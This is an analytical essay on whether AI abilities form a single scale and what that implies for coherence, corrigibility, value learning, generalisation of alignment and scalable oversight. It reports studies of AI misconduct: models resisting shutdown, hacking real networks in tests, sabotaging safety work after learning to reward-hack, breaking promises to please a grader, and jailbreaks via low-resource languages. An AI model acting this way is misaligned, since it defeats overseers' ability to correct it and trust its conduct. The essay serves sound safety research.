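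Two agents with opposite strengths can get the same score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. In one of their example games, the agent earns a reward whenever it does something different from last time, which takes memory. In another, it can rest at the bottom of a slide for a tiny reward, or climb for no reward and get a bigger one on the way down, which takes foresight. Suppose each game takes 10 bits to describe and so has a weight of 1/1,024. An agent with a good memory earns 0.8 in the first game and 0.2 in the second, while an agent with foresight earns 0.2 and 0.8. Each agent's weighted total for the two games is 1/1,024. If they do equally well everywhere else, they are equally intelligent by this measure.

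Legg and Hutter consider it an advantage that they can compare all agents "on a single scale". But the scale, like the totals in other definitions of AGI, would exist even if the skills it measures were unrelated.

The scale is also a poor measure of danger. Deep Blue scores very low on it because the program can only play chess, and complicated environments like chess get little weight. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of 2^(−1,000), and a company's computer network would take far more bits to describe. An agent could become superhuman at breaking into such networks with almost no change in its score, unless the skill also helped it in simpler environments.

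The weights also depend on the programming language used to describe the environments, a choice that *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls "highly nontrivial". Legg and Hutter point out that switching languages changes the length of any description by at most a fixed number of bits. But a difference of only 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million, which could easily reverse the ranking of two uneven agents.

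AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. At every step it considers all the computable environments that fit what it has seen, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Nobody can build it, because no program can calculate *K* for every environment. It is still useful as a limiting case, because any flaw in its behaviour can't be due to a lack of computing power.

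The mathematics of AIXI doesn't depend on a general factor of intelligence, so it still holds without one. But much of the reason to expect future AI to resemble AIXI is lost. An uneven model can improve enormously at mathematics and hardly at all at planning a project, and it isn't clear that this brings it closer to AIXI in the ways that matter for safety.

### Does competence bring coherence?

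Coherence arguments are meant to show that real systems will come to resemble ideal agents. Suppose an agent would pay a penny to swap coffee for tea, another to swap tea for cocoa, and a third to swap cocoa for coffee. After three swaps it has its original coffee and three fewer pennies. Philosophers call this a money pump. The argument is that a sufficiently advanced AI would avoid such losses, and that the only way to avoid all of them is to maximise expected utility, which means giving each outcome a number and choosing the action with the highest average. An AI that does this for outcomes in the world may have reasons to seek power and avoid being switched off.

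*There are no coherence theorems* objects that nobody has proved the middle step. The most cited theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent behaves as if it maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions. The theorem doesn't involve losses or exploitation.

One of the conditions is completeness, which requires an agent to either prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. People often seem to violate it. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still have none if the egg comes with an extra dollar. If they had been exactly indifferent, the extra dollar would have made them prefer the egg.

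Such a person could swap the egg for the album, then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, and end up worse off. But they can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option they have already turned down, a policy that never makes them act against their preferences. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends completeness with a money pump in his book *Money-Pump Arguments*, but his pumps for the other conditions assume that the agent's preferences are complete, so those arguments fail if completeness does.

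The AI researcher Rohin Shah makes a different objection. He argues that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A creature that twitches on the ground could be maximising a function that gives 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. So we learn nothing about what an AI will do from knowing that it maximises expected utility. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) sets out this objection and replies to it.

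Grace accepts the logic but thinks the relevant question is which behaviour is likely. If the creature actually wants food, its twitching is wasteful, and it has a reason to change. Its designers may also have reasons to change it, and less wasteful rivals may outcompete it. Grace expects these pressures to make agents more goal-directed on average, but doesn't know how strong they are, and notes that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

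I think Grace is right that the pressure exists, but in an uneven system it would also be uneven. Suppose a company uses the same model for purchasing and scheduling. In purchasing, the model spends $50 on a tool that saves an hour of work. In scheduling, it turns down a chance to save an hour for $25. The company could save the same hour for half the price by taking the $25 option instead, but it will only notice if someone compares the two departments. Developers will probably train away waste that shows up in their measurements, and may never find the rest.

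Coherence arguments therefore hold in a weaker form. They give some reason to expect a system to pursue goals consistently in domains where inconsistency is damaging and visible, but no reason to assume that it pursues the same goals in everything it does. "Sufficiently advanced" would also have to mean advanced in the domain in question.

### The Hot Mess study

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) questioned the assumption that a superintelligent AI would be "supercoherent", and pointed out that people are the smartest creatures on the planet and still "a hot mess". In a survey, one group of people ranked animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

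Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this idea on AI models, with Sohl-Dickstein as one of the researchers. They gave each model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always says 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias. A model that says 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has a squared error of 9, but all of it comes from variance because its average answer is right. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

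The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025 and well behind the best models of late 2026. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a mathematical procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface.

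The clearest finding was that the longer models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This held even among attempts at the same question, where longer and shorter attempts were about equally accurate.

The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were about as inconsistent or slightly more so. In the imitation task, bias fell faster than variance as model size increased, so the models may have learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, but an agent can't use averaging to correct an action it has already taken, such as sending an email.

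Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a goal nobody intended. They recommend relatively more research on badly chosen training goals, which could still cause consistent harm.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* replies that the measure has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would get nearly the maximum incoherence score, even though it rarely makes mistakes. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent.

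A model can score as more incoherent just because it misbehaves less often. In Anthropic's simulation of its cybersecurity incidents, Claude Mythos 5 did severe harm in about 80% of runs and the two newer models in about 30%. Suppose a harmful run counts as 1 and a harmless one as 0, where 0 is the target. If a model causes harm with probability *p*, its squared bias is *p*², its variance is *p*(1 − *p*) and its total error is *p*. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it equals 1 − *p*, which is about 0.2 for Mythos 5 and 0.7 for the newer models.

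The same arithmetic makes the finding about length more convincing. Longer tasks are usually harder, so models fail at them more often. In this simple case, more failures would lower incoherence, but Hägele and colleagues found that incoherence rose.

Inconsistent failure also doesn't show that a system has no goal. A weak chess player wants to win every game but loses in a different way each time. The critique similarly argues that the small models in the imitation task missed the target because they lacked ability, so their failures aren't evidence about what larger models would try to do. Success can also be evidence of a stable aim, since a model that completes a day-long programming job has kept to one aim throughout. The study doesn't measure how consistent successful attempts are.

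In the comments on the critique, the study's team agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. In a further reply, the team argued that inconsistent errors would still be good news, because a model that pursued a wrong goal wouldn't pursue the same one every time. They added that a model's secret plan would show up as bias, but that is only true if the model acts on the plan during the test. A model that behaved well whenever researchers were measuring it would show neither biased nor inconsistent errors.

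The study gives some reason to doubt that competence automatically brings coherence, particularly on long tasks, but little reason to expect that capable systems will have no lasting goals.

### Corrigibility

An AI is corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) requires such a system to let its programmers change it or turn it off, to avoid deceiving them, and to repair its safety measures if they break, or at least report the fault. Any new agents it creates must be corrigible too.

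They focused on a simple case, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, but it shouldn't try to prevent or cause the press. The rest of the time it should do its job.

An obvious design is to reward the agent for its job if nobody presses the button, and give it a fixed reward *c* for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the job is worth 10 and the chance of a press is 50%. For a cost of 1, the agent can talk the programmers round and cut the chance to 10%. Its options are worth

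- leaving the programmers alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5*c* = 5 + 0.5*c*
- talking them round: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*c* = 8.1 + 0.1*c*.

The agent will persuade them not to press the button if *c* is below 7.75. Now suppose it can instead raise the chance of a press to 90%, perhaps by doing something alarming, but this lowers the value of the job by 1. That option is worth 0.9 + 0.9*c*, so the agent will take it if *c* is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues proved that there are always thresholds like these. Setting *c* to 10, the full value of the job, makes the agent indifferent to the button, so it has no incentive to prevent or cause a press.

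But an indifferent agent has no reason to keep the shutdown button working either. *Human Control* (2023) points out that such an agent doesn't prepare for a shutdown instruction, so it may build helpers that ignore one.

None of this requires a broadly capable agent. *A pedagogical guide to corrigibility* describes the results as straightforward consequences of maximising expected utility. The agent needs to be able to predict how its actions affect the button and to take at least one action that changes the odds of shutdown. Soares and colleagues write that the problem appears only in agents with "enough autonomy and general intelligence" to consider options such as disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button or manipulating the programmers. But these options take different skills, and any one of them would be enough. A programming agent might be able to disable the code even if it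 is very bad at persuasion.

An agent that doesn't take its own shutdown into account has no reason to prevent it. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes learning algorithms that act as though nobody will interrupt them. This ignorance may be hard to preserve in a language model trained on thousands of stories about robots and off switches.

Language models already resist shutdown in some circumstances. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown requests, GPT-5 stopped resisting altogether and o3 nearly did, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the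 time.

Thorstad doesn't think this shows much about catastrophe. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to shut down, and nothing harmful would have happened if the models had carried on. He makes a similar objection to the theorems. One, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, shows that under certain conditions an agent will prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it expects to do better that way. Thorstad compares such an agent to his dog, which wants to eat disgusting things but drops them when told to. An agent might want to continue yet stop when asked, especially since the request is evidence that continuing would be dangerous.

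Another theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. Thorstad replies that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one. The reply is plausible, but it relies on generality more than the theorem does, because it requires the model's good behaviour to carry over to a new situation.

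Some proposed solutions rely on possibilities that the coherence arguments leave open. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in simple grid games to have no preference between games of different lengths, and therefore no reason to prolong their own. Completeness rules out this sort of gap in an agent's preferences. Thorstad objects that such agents give up reward. If a short game offers one coin and a long one offers 100, an agent that chooses each half the time will collect 50.5 coins on average, although it could have had 100 every time.

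The problem of corrigibility stays the same if general intelligence is not a coherent category, because it arises for any system that plans, can foresee its own shutdown and can influence it. Thorstad's doubts are about how often real systems will be inclined to resist shutdown and how much harm they would do, which depend on their propensities and particular skills.

### Value learning and the off switch

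Another approach, called value learning, is to build an AI whose goal is to do what people want but which has to learn what that is. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) that such an AI can have a positive reason to leave its off switch alone.

A robot is considering an action but isn't sure whether its owner would like the result. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and let her decide. Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. If she always decides correctly, she will allow the action only if it is good for her, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

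If she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, she sometimes blocks the good action and sometimes allows the bad one. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e* = 6 − 14*e*.

This is better than switching off as long as *e* is below 3/7, or about 43%.

The more confident the robot is, the less human error it will tolerate:

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting immediately | Value of deferring | Robot defers if *e* is below |
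|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14*e* | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11*e* | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2% |

A robot with a less reliable owner switches itself off in the first row and acts without consulting her in the other two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. They also consider people who make most of their mistakes when little is at stake, a more realistic assumption than a fixed error rate.

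The calculation depends on how often the human is right about the kind of decision at hand, not on her general intelligence. Suppose she makes the wrong call on 5% of travel bookings and 40% of tax questions, and the robot is 90% confident in both. If it knows both figures, it will defer to her on travel and bypass her on tax. If it treats her as having a single level of competence and the two jobs are equally common, it will assume an error rate of 22.5% and bypass her on both, losing her supervision on travel, where she is good at it.

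The robot's confidence also has to be accurate in each domain. Suppose it is 99% sure about actions that are good only 60% of the time, and its owner makes 5% errors. It will act immediately, even though the actual expected value of acting is −2 and that of deferring is 5.3. An uneven model could be well calibrated in mathematics and badly overconfident about business strategy, so testing its calibration in one domain wouldn't be enough.

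Later versions of the game add more conditions for deference. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when people are imperfectly rational, the robot will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about what they want. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), each player may know things that the other doesn't, and the robot defers to a better-informed person but never to a less-informed one. This could be a serious problem as models overtake people, although models with uneven abilities would do so at different times in different fields. The original paper also acknowledges that if the robot can learn about its owner's wishes in some other way, it may disable the switch, find out, and then decide what to do. Deference then depends on how the robot can get information, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out.

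Soares and colleagues had already objected to relying on uncertainty. Suppose programmers tell an AI to maximise people's inner satisfaction, whatever that turns out to involve. The AI might try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them, because it is uncertain about the details of its goal but doesn't doubt the programmers' mistaken description of it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes the related objection that the off-switch result applies only to an AI that is already trying to serve people, which nobody knows how to guarantee.

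Value learning survives if researchers restate it domain by domain and measure human reliability and the AI's calibration separately for each kind of decision. The method also needs the AI to have the same aim in every domain. If a model had learned to serve its owner when booking her travel but to sell products to her when doing her taxes, it would have a reason to keep its off switch working only while it was booking travel.

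## Does good behaviour carry over between domains?

Developers train a model to behave well in a sample of situations and rely on that behaviour carrying over to the rest. They cannot train it separately for each of the thousands of jobs it may be given, such as booking travel or preparing tax returns.

### How developers train behaviour

A language model first learns to predict text, which gives it many skills but no consistent way of treating people. Developers then train it to act as an assistant, usually with a mix of methods.

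In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers reward the language model for answers that the second model rates highly. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes repeating this process every week or so with new comparisons. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* proposes basing some of the reward on written rules, so that fewer human judgements are needed.

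Anthropic's Constitutional AI also uses written principles. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers to follow them, and feedback from an AI then reinforces the principles. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (OpenAI, June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues cite evidence that the single principle "do what's best for humanity" partly covers faults that nobody had listed.

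Character training aims to shape traits such as honesty or caution. Marks and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of why this might work. They think a model learns from its initial training text to imitate a huge number of characters, and that later training selects one of them, the Assistant, and adjusts its traits.

All these methods assume that propensities carry over between domains, but not that abilities do. For example, a waiter may know the wine list by heart but be unable to add up a bill. He will make more mistakes with the bill, but he can still be as honest about it as he is about the wine.

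### Do capabilities generalise further than alignment?

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, argued in 2022 that an AI's capabilities will generalise further than its alignment. His main analogy is evolution, which selected our ancestors for having descendants. Their abilities carried over to problems that none of them had faced, such as landing on the moon. But the aim of having descendants didn't carry over, as people who understand how reproduction works still use contraception.

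One reason to expect the same of AI is that experience corrects false beliefs in every domain but doesn't correct bad aims. If an engineer is wrong about steel, the bridge may fall, but an engineer who wants to cheat the client can still build a sound one.

Soares expects a system to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without much specific training in each, and its good behaviour to prove shallow at the same time. This is much less likely if skills have no common source. Capability would then not outrun alignment everywhere at once, so we would have to compare the two in each domain. If neither carried over to a new domain, the model would behave badly there but also lack skill. The danger would lie in domains where only the skill carried over, and an uneven system might have just a few of those. Developers could learn from the first failures while the model was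 still weak elsewhere, though good behaviour in many domains wouldn't guarantee it in a new one.

The Claude models that broke into real organisations during cybersecurity tests fit this pattern. Their hacking skills carried over from exercises to real networks, but whatever restraint they had learned mostly didn't. The analogy with evolution is imperfect, though, because developers can inspect their models and choose new training examples, which evolution couldn't do. Whether alignment falls behind capabilities therefore depends partly on what developers train models to do.

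### From insecure code to bank robbery

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models that already behaved well, training them further on a small set of 6,000 requests for help with Python, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. The models learned to write insecure code, as expected, but they also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It didn't appear when the examples contained secure code, or when they presented the insecure code as educational.

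The educational version matters because its code was insecure too, but writing it was helpful because a class had asked for it. So what spread was probably something about the kind of assistant that would slip flawed code into an unsuspecting user's project, rather than the habit of writing bad code.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports the same effect from training on wrong advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned after fine-tuning, so the effect is unlikely to be just a loss of safety training.

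Wang and colleagues then looked for the cause inside GPT-4o, using a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into simpler "features". From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased most after fine-tuning and strengthened each one in the original model. The ten with the most control over misalignment included a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. A new identity, such as a "bad boy persona", also appeared in the reasoning of some reasoning models that the researchers had rewarded for bad answers.

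The persona involved in emergent misalignment may exist before a model becomes misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports extracting it before any misaligned model existed. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open models and linked persona features to web pages about villains and domination. They produced misalignment rates of up to 62% by strengthening single features in well-behaved models.

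A model can have a general propensity, such as a persona, without having a general ability. Playing a villain takes no particular skill in law or cookery, so a persona can affect a model's conduct in both even if its abilities in them are unrelated. However, Wang and colleagues measured misalignment with only 44 questions, and some of these, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, practically invite a villainous reply. It also took only 200 harmless examples to remove the effect after the insecure-code training.

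### What spreads with reward hacking

Developers wouldn't deliberately train a product on insecure code, but they can accidentally teach a model to cheat. A model reward-hacks when it earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't intend, for example by making a program skip the tests it should pass.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real coding tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that at about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work.

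In one remedy that sounds counterproductive, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat but no longer became more broadly misaligned. This fits the result with educational code, since permission changes what cheating implies about the cheater.

Wang and colleagues found a narrower effect when they tested reward hacking on real coding tasks. The model became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Bad behaviour can apparently spread to related kinds of misconduct without making a model behave badly in general.

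Traits can also spread without any persona, simply because they happen to accompany success. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, one round of training changes the share of answers that have a trait by

Cov(*w*, *z*) / (average of *w*),

where *z* is 1 for answers with the trait and 0 for the rest, and *w* is the weight that training gives each answer. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, 50 with a confident explanation and 50 with a hesitant one. Of the confident ones, 30 pass their tests, compared with 20 of the hesitant ones. Training gives programs that pass a weight of 2 and programs that fail a weight of 1. The average weight is 1.5 and the covariance is 0.05, so the share of confident explanations rises by 0.05/1.5, from 50% to 53.3%. After ten such rounds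 it would be 79%, although nobody had rewarded confidence.

Soubki and colleagues found that estimates of this kind closely matched the changes they measured in language models. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues propose another mathematical framework, which would let researchers test their arguments about why traits spread by measuring the training pressures behind them. But the calculation above covers only the tasks in training, so it does not predict whether the confident tone would also appear in medical advice.

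### Models that side with the grader

A reward-seeking model works out what would earn a high reward and does that, whether or not it involves cheating, so reward-seeking is different from reward hacking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives an example of a model that behaves as intended for the wrong reason. The model could fake its test results but doesn't, because a grader would probably notice.

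Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this trait in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the model's grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty; in the other, these preferences are reversed. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then do a coding task that it couldn't complete without that tool.

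| Stage of training | Broke its promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke fewer promises than the early one when it had learned that the grader valued honesty, and far more when it had learned the opposite.

The trend also appeared in harmless coding style choices, such as which loop to use. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the models' preferences changed comparatively little.

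The result may not apply to every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no effect. The check is useful because outsiders can't get the intermediate versions of o3, but it doesn't explain why the two models differ.

The usual way to make good behaviour carry over is to train on more varied tasks, but this could also make reward-seeking more common. *Physics of RL* proposes this hypothesis and supports it with a toy model in which enough variety lets reward-seeking take over even if it starts out very rare.

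Suppose a model is trained on 10,000 tasks, divided evenly by kind. A trick that works on only one kind can earn a reward 1,000 times if there are ten kinds, but only ten times if there are 1,000. Working out what the grader rewards is useful on all 10,000 tasks in both cases.

Seeking reward is a strategy that works across many kinds of task, but so is sincerely trying to do what the user wants. Training on varied tasks favours both over tricks that work only on particular tasks, but it doesn't favour one over the other. If the grader judges correctly, they earn the same reward, and if it makes mistakes, the reward-seeker earns more. Adding new kinds of task with equally unreliable graders therefore won't remove the reward-seeker's advantage.

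### From health advice to honest code

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether good conduct can carry over between domains as bad conduct does. They generated realistic conversations that called for traits such as truthfulness, caution and openness to correction, and used them for 5% of a model's reinforcement learning. A comparison model got the same amount of training without them. The first model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment and benefit to users, and significantly worse on three. Its average gain was 9.1 percentage points.

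In a stricter version, the special conversations were all about health, and the model still did better on 17 of 19 tests outside health. One of these tests uses coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating. The health-trained model scored 40% for not cheating, while the comparison model scored 14%.

The gain came from what the researchers rewarded, since rewarding general helpfulness in the same conversations had no significant effect. The model refused more often than the comparison model on the alignment tests (24% of the time versus 13%), but this doesn't explain the gain. On questions that both models answered, it still did better on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 11 points. Another possible explanation is that the model had become better at recognising tests. On 16 tests based on real use of OpenAI's products, it did better on 14, but by an average of only 3.6 points.

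Good behaviour seems to carry over from one test to another less than ability does. Across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average rank correlation between alignment tests was 0.107. That is more than chance would produce, but well below the median of 0.73 that Epoch AI found for capability benchmarks. Squaring these figures shows that models' ranks on one test account for about 1% of the variation in their ranks on another for alignment, and 53% for capability. The comparison is rough, because Epoch AI covered a much wider range of models, which raises correlations.

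One kind of training can improve most of these scores even though the scores are almost uncorrelated across existing models. Those correlations depend on which faults developers happened to fix in each model, while the experiment measured what happens when developers deliberately change a single model.

### Good conduct in chat and bad conduct at work

MacDiarmid and colleagues put the model they had taught to cheat through ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts. It then behaved well in chat-style tests but was still misaligned when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training helped. Højmark and colleagues suggest that reward-seeking could also depend on the setting, because agent tasks often resemble reinforcement learning tasks and ordinary conversations don't.

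Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misconduct as severe as its models' break-ins. It has since added tests for such behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no legitimate solution. It also reported that the biased reasoning behind the incidents was less common in newer models, and tentatively attributed this to changes in training.

Good conduct can also fail to carry over between languages. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into languages with little training text, such as Zulu. For 79% of the requests, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer in at least one of these languages, compared with less than 1% in English. This is a small, clear case of what Soares describes, because GPT-4's ability to help carried over to Zulu better than its training to refuse. GPT-4 is long out of date, so these figures don't apply to current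 models.

### Is alignment against misuse brittle?

Narayanan and Kapoor think aligning models against misuse is inherently brittle, because whether a request is harmful often depends on context the model doesn't have. A criminal who wants to trick a company's employees might ask a model to summarise someone's public profile, then to write that person a friendly email. Both requests look like ordinary marketing. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences outside the model, such as in the email systems that receive these messages.

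Jagadeesh and colleagues have a partial reply, since their training made good behaviour harder to dislodge. When they instructed the comparison model to act as a bad medical adviser, its average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144. The specially trained model's score fell only from 0.455 to 0.336. They also fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, as in the experiments on emergent misalignment. On a general test of misalignment, the specially trained model's score fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that hadn't yet had reinforcement learning. The second comparison is weaker evidence, because any large amount of reinforcement learning might have had the same effect.

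So brittleness is a matter of degree, and developers can reduce it. But Narayanan and Kapoor's main point still holds for misuse, because even a model that resists bad instructions has no information about what the sender of a friendly email is planning. The point applies much less to training a model not to misbehave on its own account, since a model that is about to break a promise or fake a test result usually has all the context it needs.

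### The cost of testing domain by domain

Behavioural training depends on propensities that extend beyond the training tasks and on rewards accurate enough to strengthen the right ones, but not on a single ability behind a model's skills. The experiments suggest that both good and bad conduct carry over to new domains, but not reliably enough for developers to test a model in one domain and trust it in the rest.

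Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in one task out of 1,000. A developer who wants a 95% chance of seeing this at least once needs about 3,000 tests. If the model's conduct were the same everywhere, any 3,000 tasks would do. If it could differ between 20 domains, and between chat and agent work in each, the developer would need 3,000 tests for each of 40 combinations, or 120,000 in total. Starting where the model is most skilled would make sense, because its misconduct could do the most harm there.

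Developers could run 120,000 tests and still draw the wrong conclusion about a reward-seeking model, which might behave well in all of them because it expects a grader to check. They would also have to vary what the model believes about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did. On the same task, their late version of o3 broke its promise 9% or 87% of the time, depending on which documents it had learned from.

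## Can oversight work without a single scale of ability?

Training good behaviour only works if someone can recognise it, which gets harder when models do work that their supervisors can't do themselves. Scalable oversight is the search for ways round this problem, and researchers usually describe it as a weaker judge supervising a stronger system. When both sides have uneven abilities, it can be hard to tell which is weaker. For example, an accountant may know less tax law than the model she supervises but be much better at noticing an odd receipt.

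A "weaker" judge could mean one who is less able overall or less able at the task in question. In either case, we can't infer whether the judge can check the work, because checking work takes different skills from producing it. Anyone who knows the rules can check a completed sudoku, including people who couldn't have solved it, but even an expert can't quickly check a five-year business plan.

### Debate

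In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question while a human judge decides which one wins. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. If lies are harder to defend than to refute, the best strategy is to be honest.

Suppose two debaters disagree about the result of a calculation with 1,024 steps, which is too long for the judge to check. Each debater states the value at the halfway point. If the values match, the mistake must be in the second half, and if they differ, it must be in the first. The debaters then split the faulty half in the same way. After ten rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge then checks.

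The judge in a debate could be much worse than the debaters at everything except checking a single step, so debate doesn't depend on how the two sides compare overall. It does need disputes that break down into steps the judge can check, and an honest debater who can find the mistaken step. The debaters should also be about equally good at the subject, or the better one might win with the wrong answer. Two copies of the same model meet this condition in every subject, even if the model is much better at some subjects than others. But the model could be better at constructing misleading arguments than at exposing them, which would give the copy with the wrong answer an advantage.

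*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) adds that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge, and that some positions may be easier to argue for, whether or not they are true.

### Recursive reward modelling

Jan Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, also in 2018. Developers first train AI assistants on tasks that people can judge unaided. The assistants then help people judge harder tasks, which lets developers train better assistants, and so on. If a town wanted AI to design its water supply, one assistant could check the design's cost, another could check the water pressure, and a third could check whether it meets safety rules. The engineer in charge would read three short reports instead of thousands of pages of plans.

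The assistants can be narrow, and none has to be able to design a water supply. The method assumes that judging a design is easier than producing it, and that the separate checks cover everything that matters.

The panel's average success rate can mislead developers when some assistants are weaker than others. Suppose the cost and pressure assistants each catch 95% of serious flaws in their own area, while the safety assistant catches 50%. If flaws are equally common in all three areas, the panel catches 80% of them. But developers train the designing model on the panel's verdicts, so it is penalised for nearly every cost or pressure flaw and only half of the safety flaws. As training removes the flaws the panel catches, safety flaws will make up a growing share of those that remain, and the panel's success rate will fall towards 50%. This can happen even if the designing model has no intention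 to deceive. Developers therefore need to know how good the panel is in its weakest area.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Debate and recursive reward modelling try to improve the judge's verdicts. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied what a strong model can learn from verdicts that are often wrong. They trained strong models on answers from weaker ones, and the students often outperformed their teachers. With some adjustments to the training, GPT-4 reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks after learning from a model about as capable as GPT-2. The students probably do better because they already have the relevant knowledge, and the teachers' answers mainly show them which task to do.

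Researchers measure success by the "performance gap recovered":

(student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score),

where the ceiling is the score the student would reach if it trained on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

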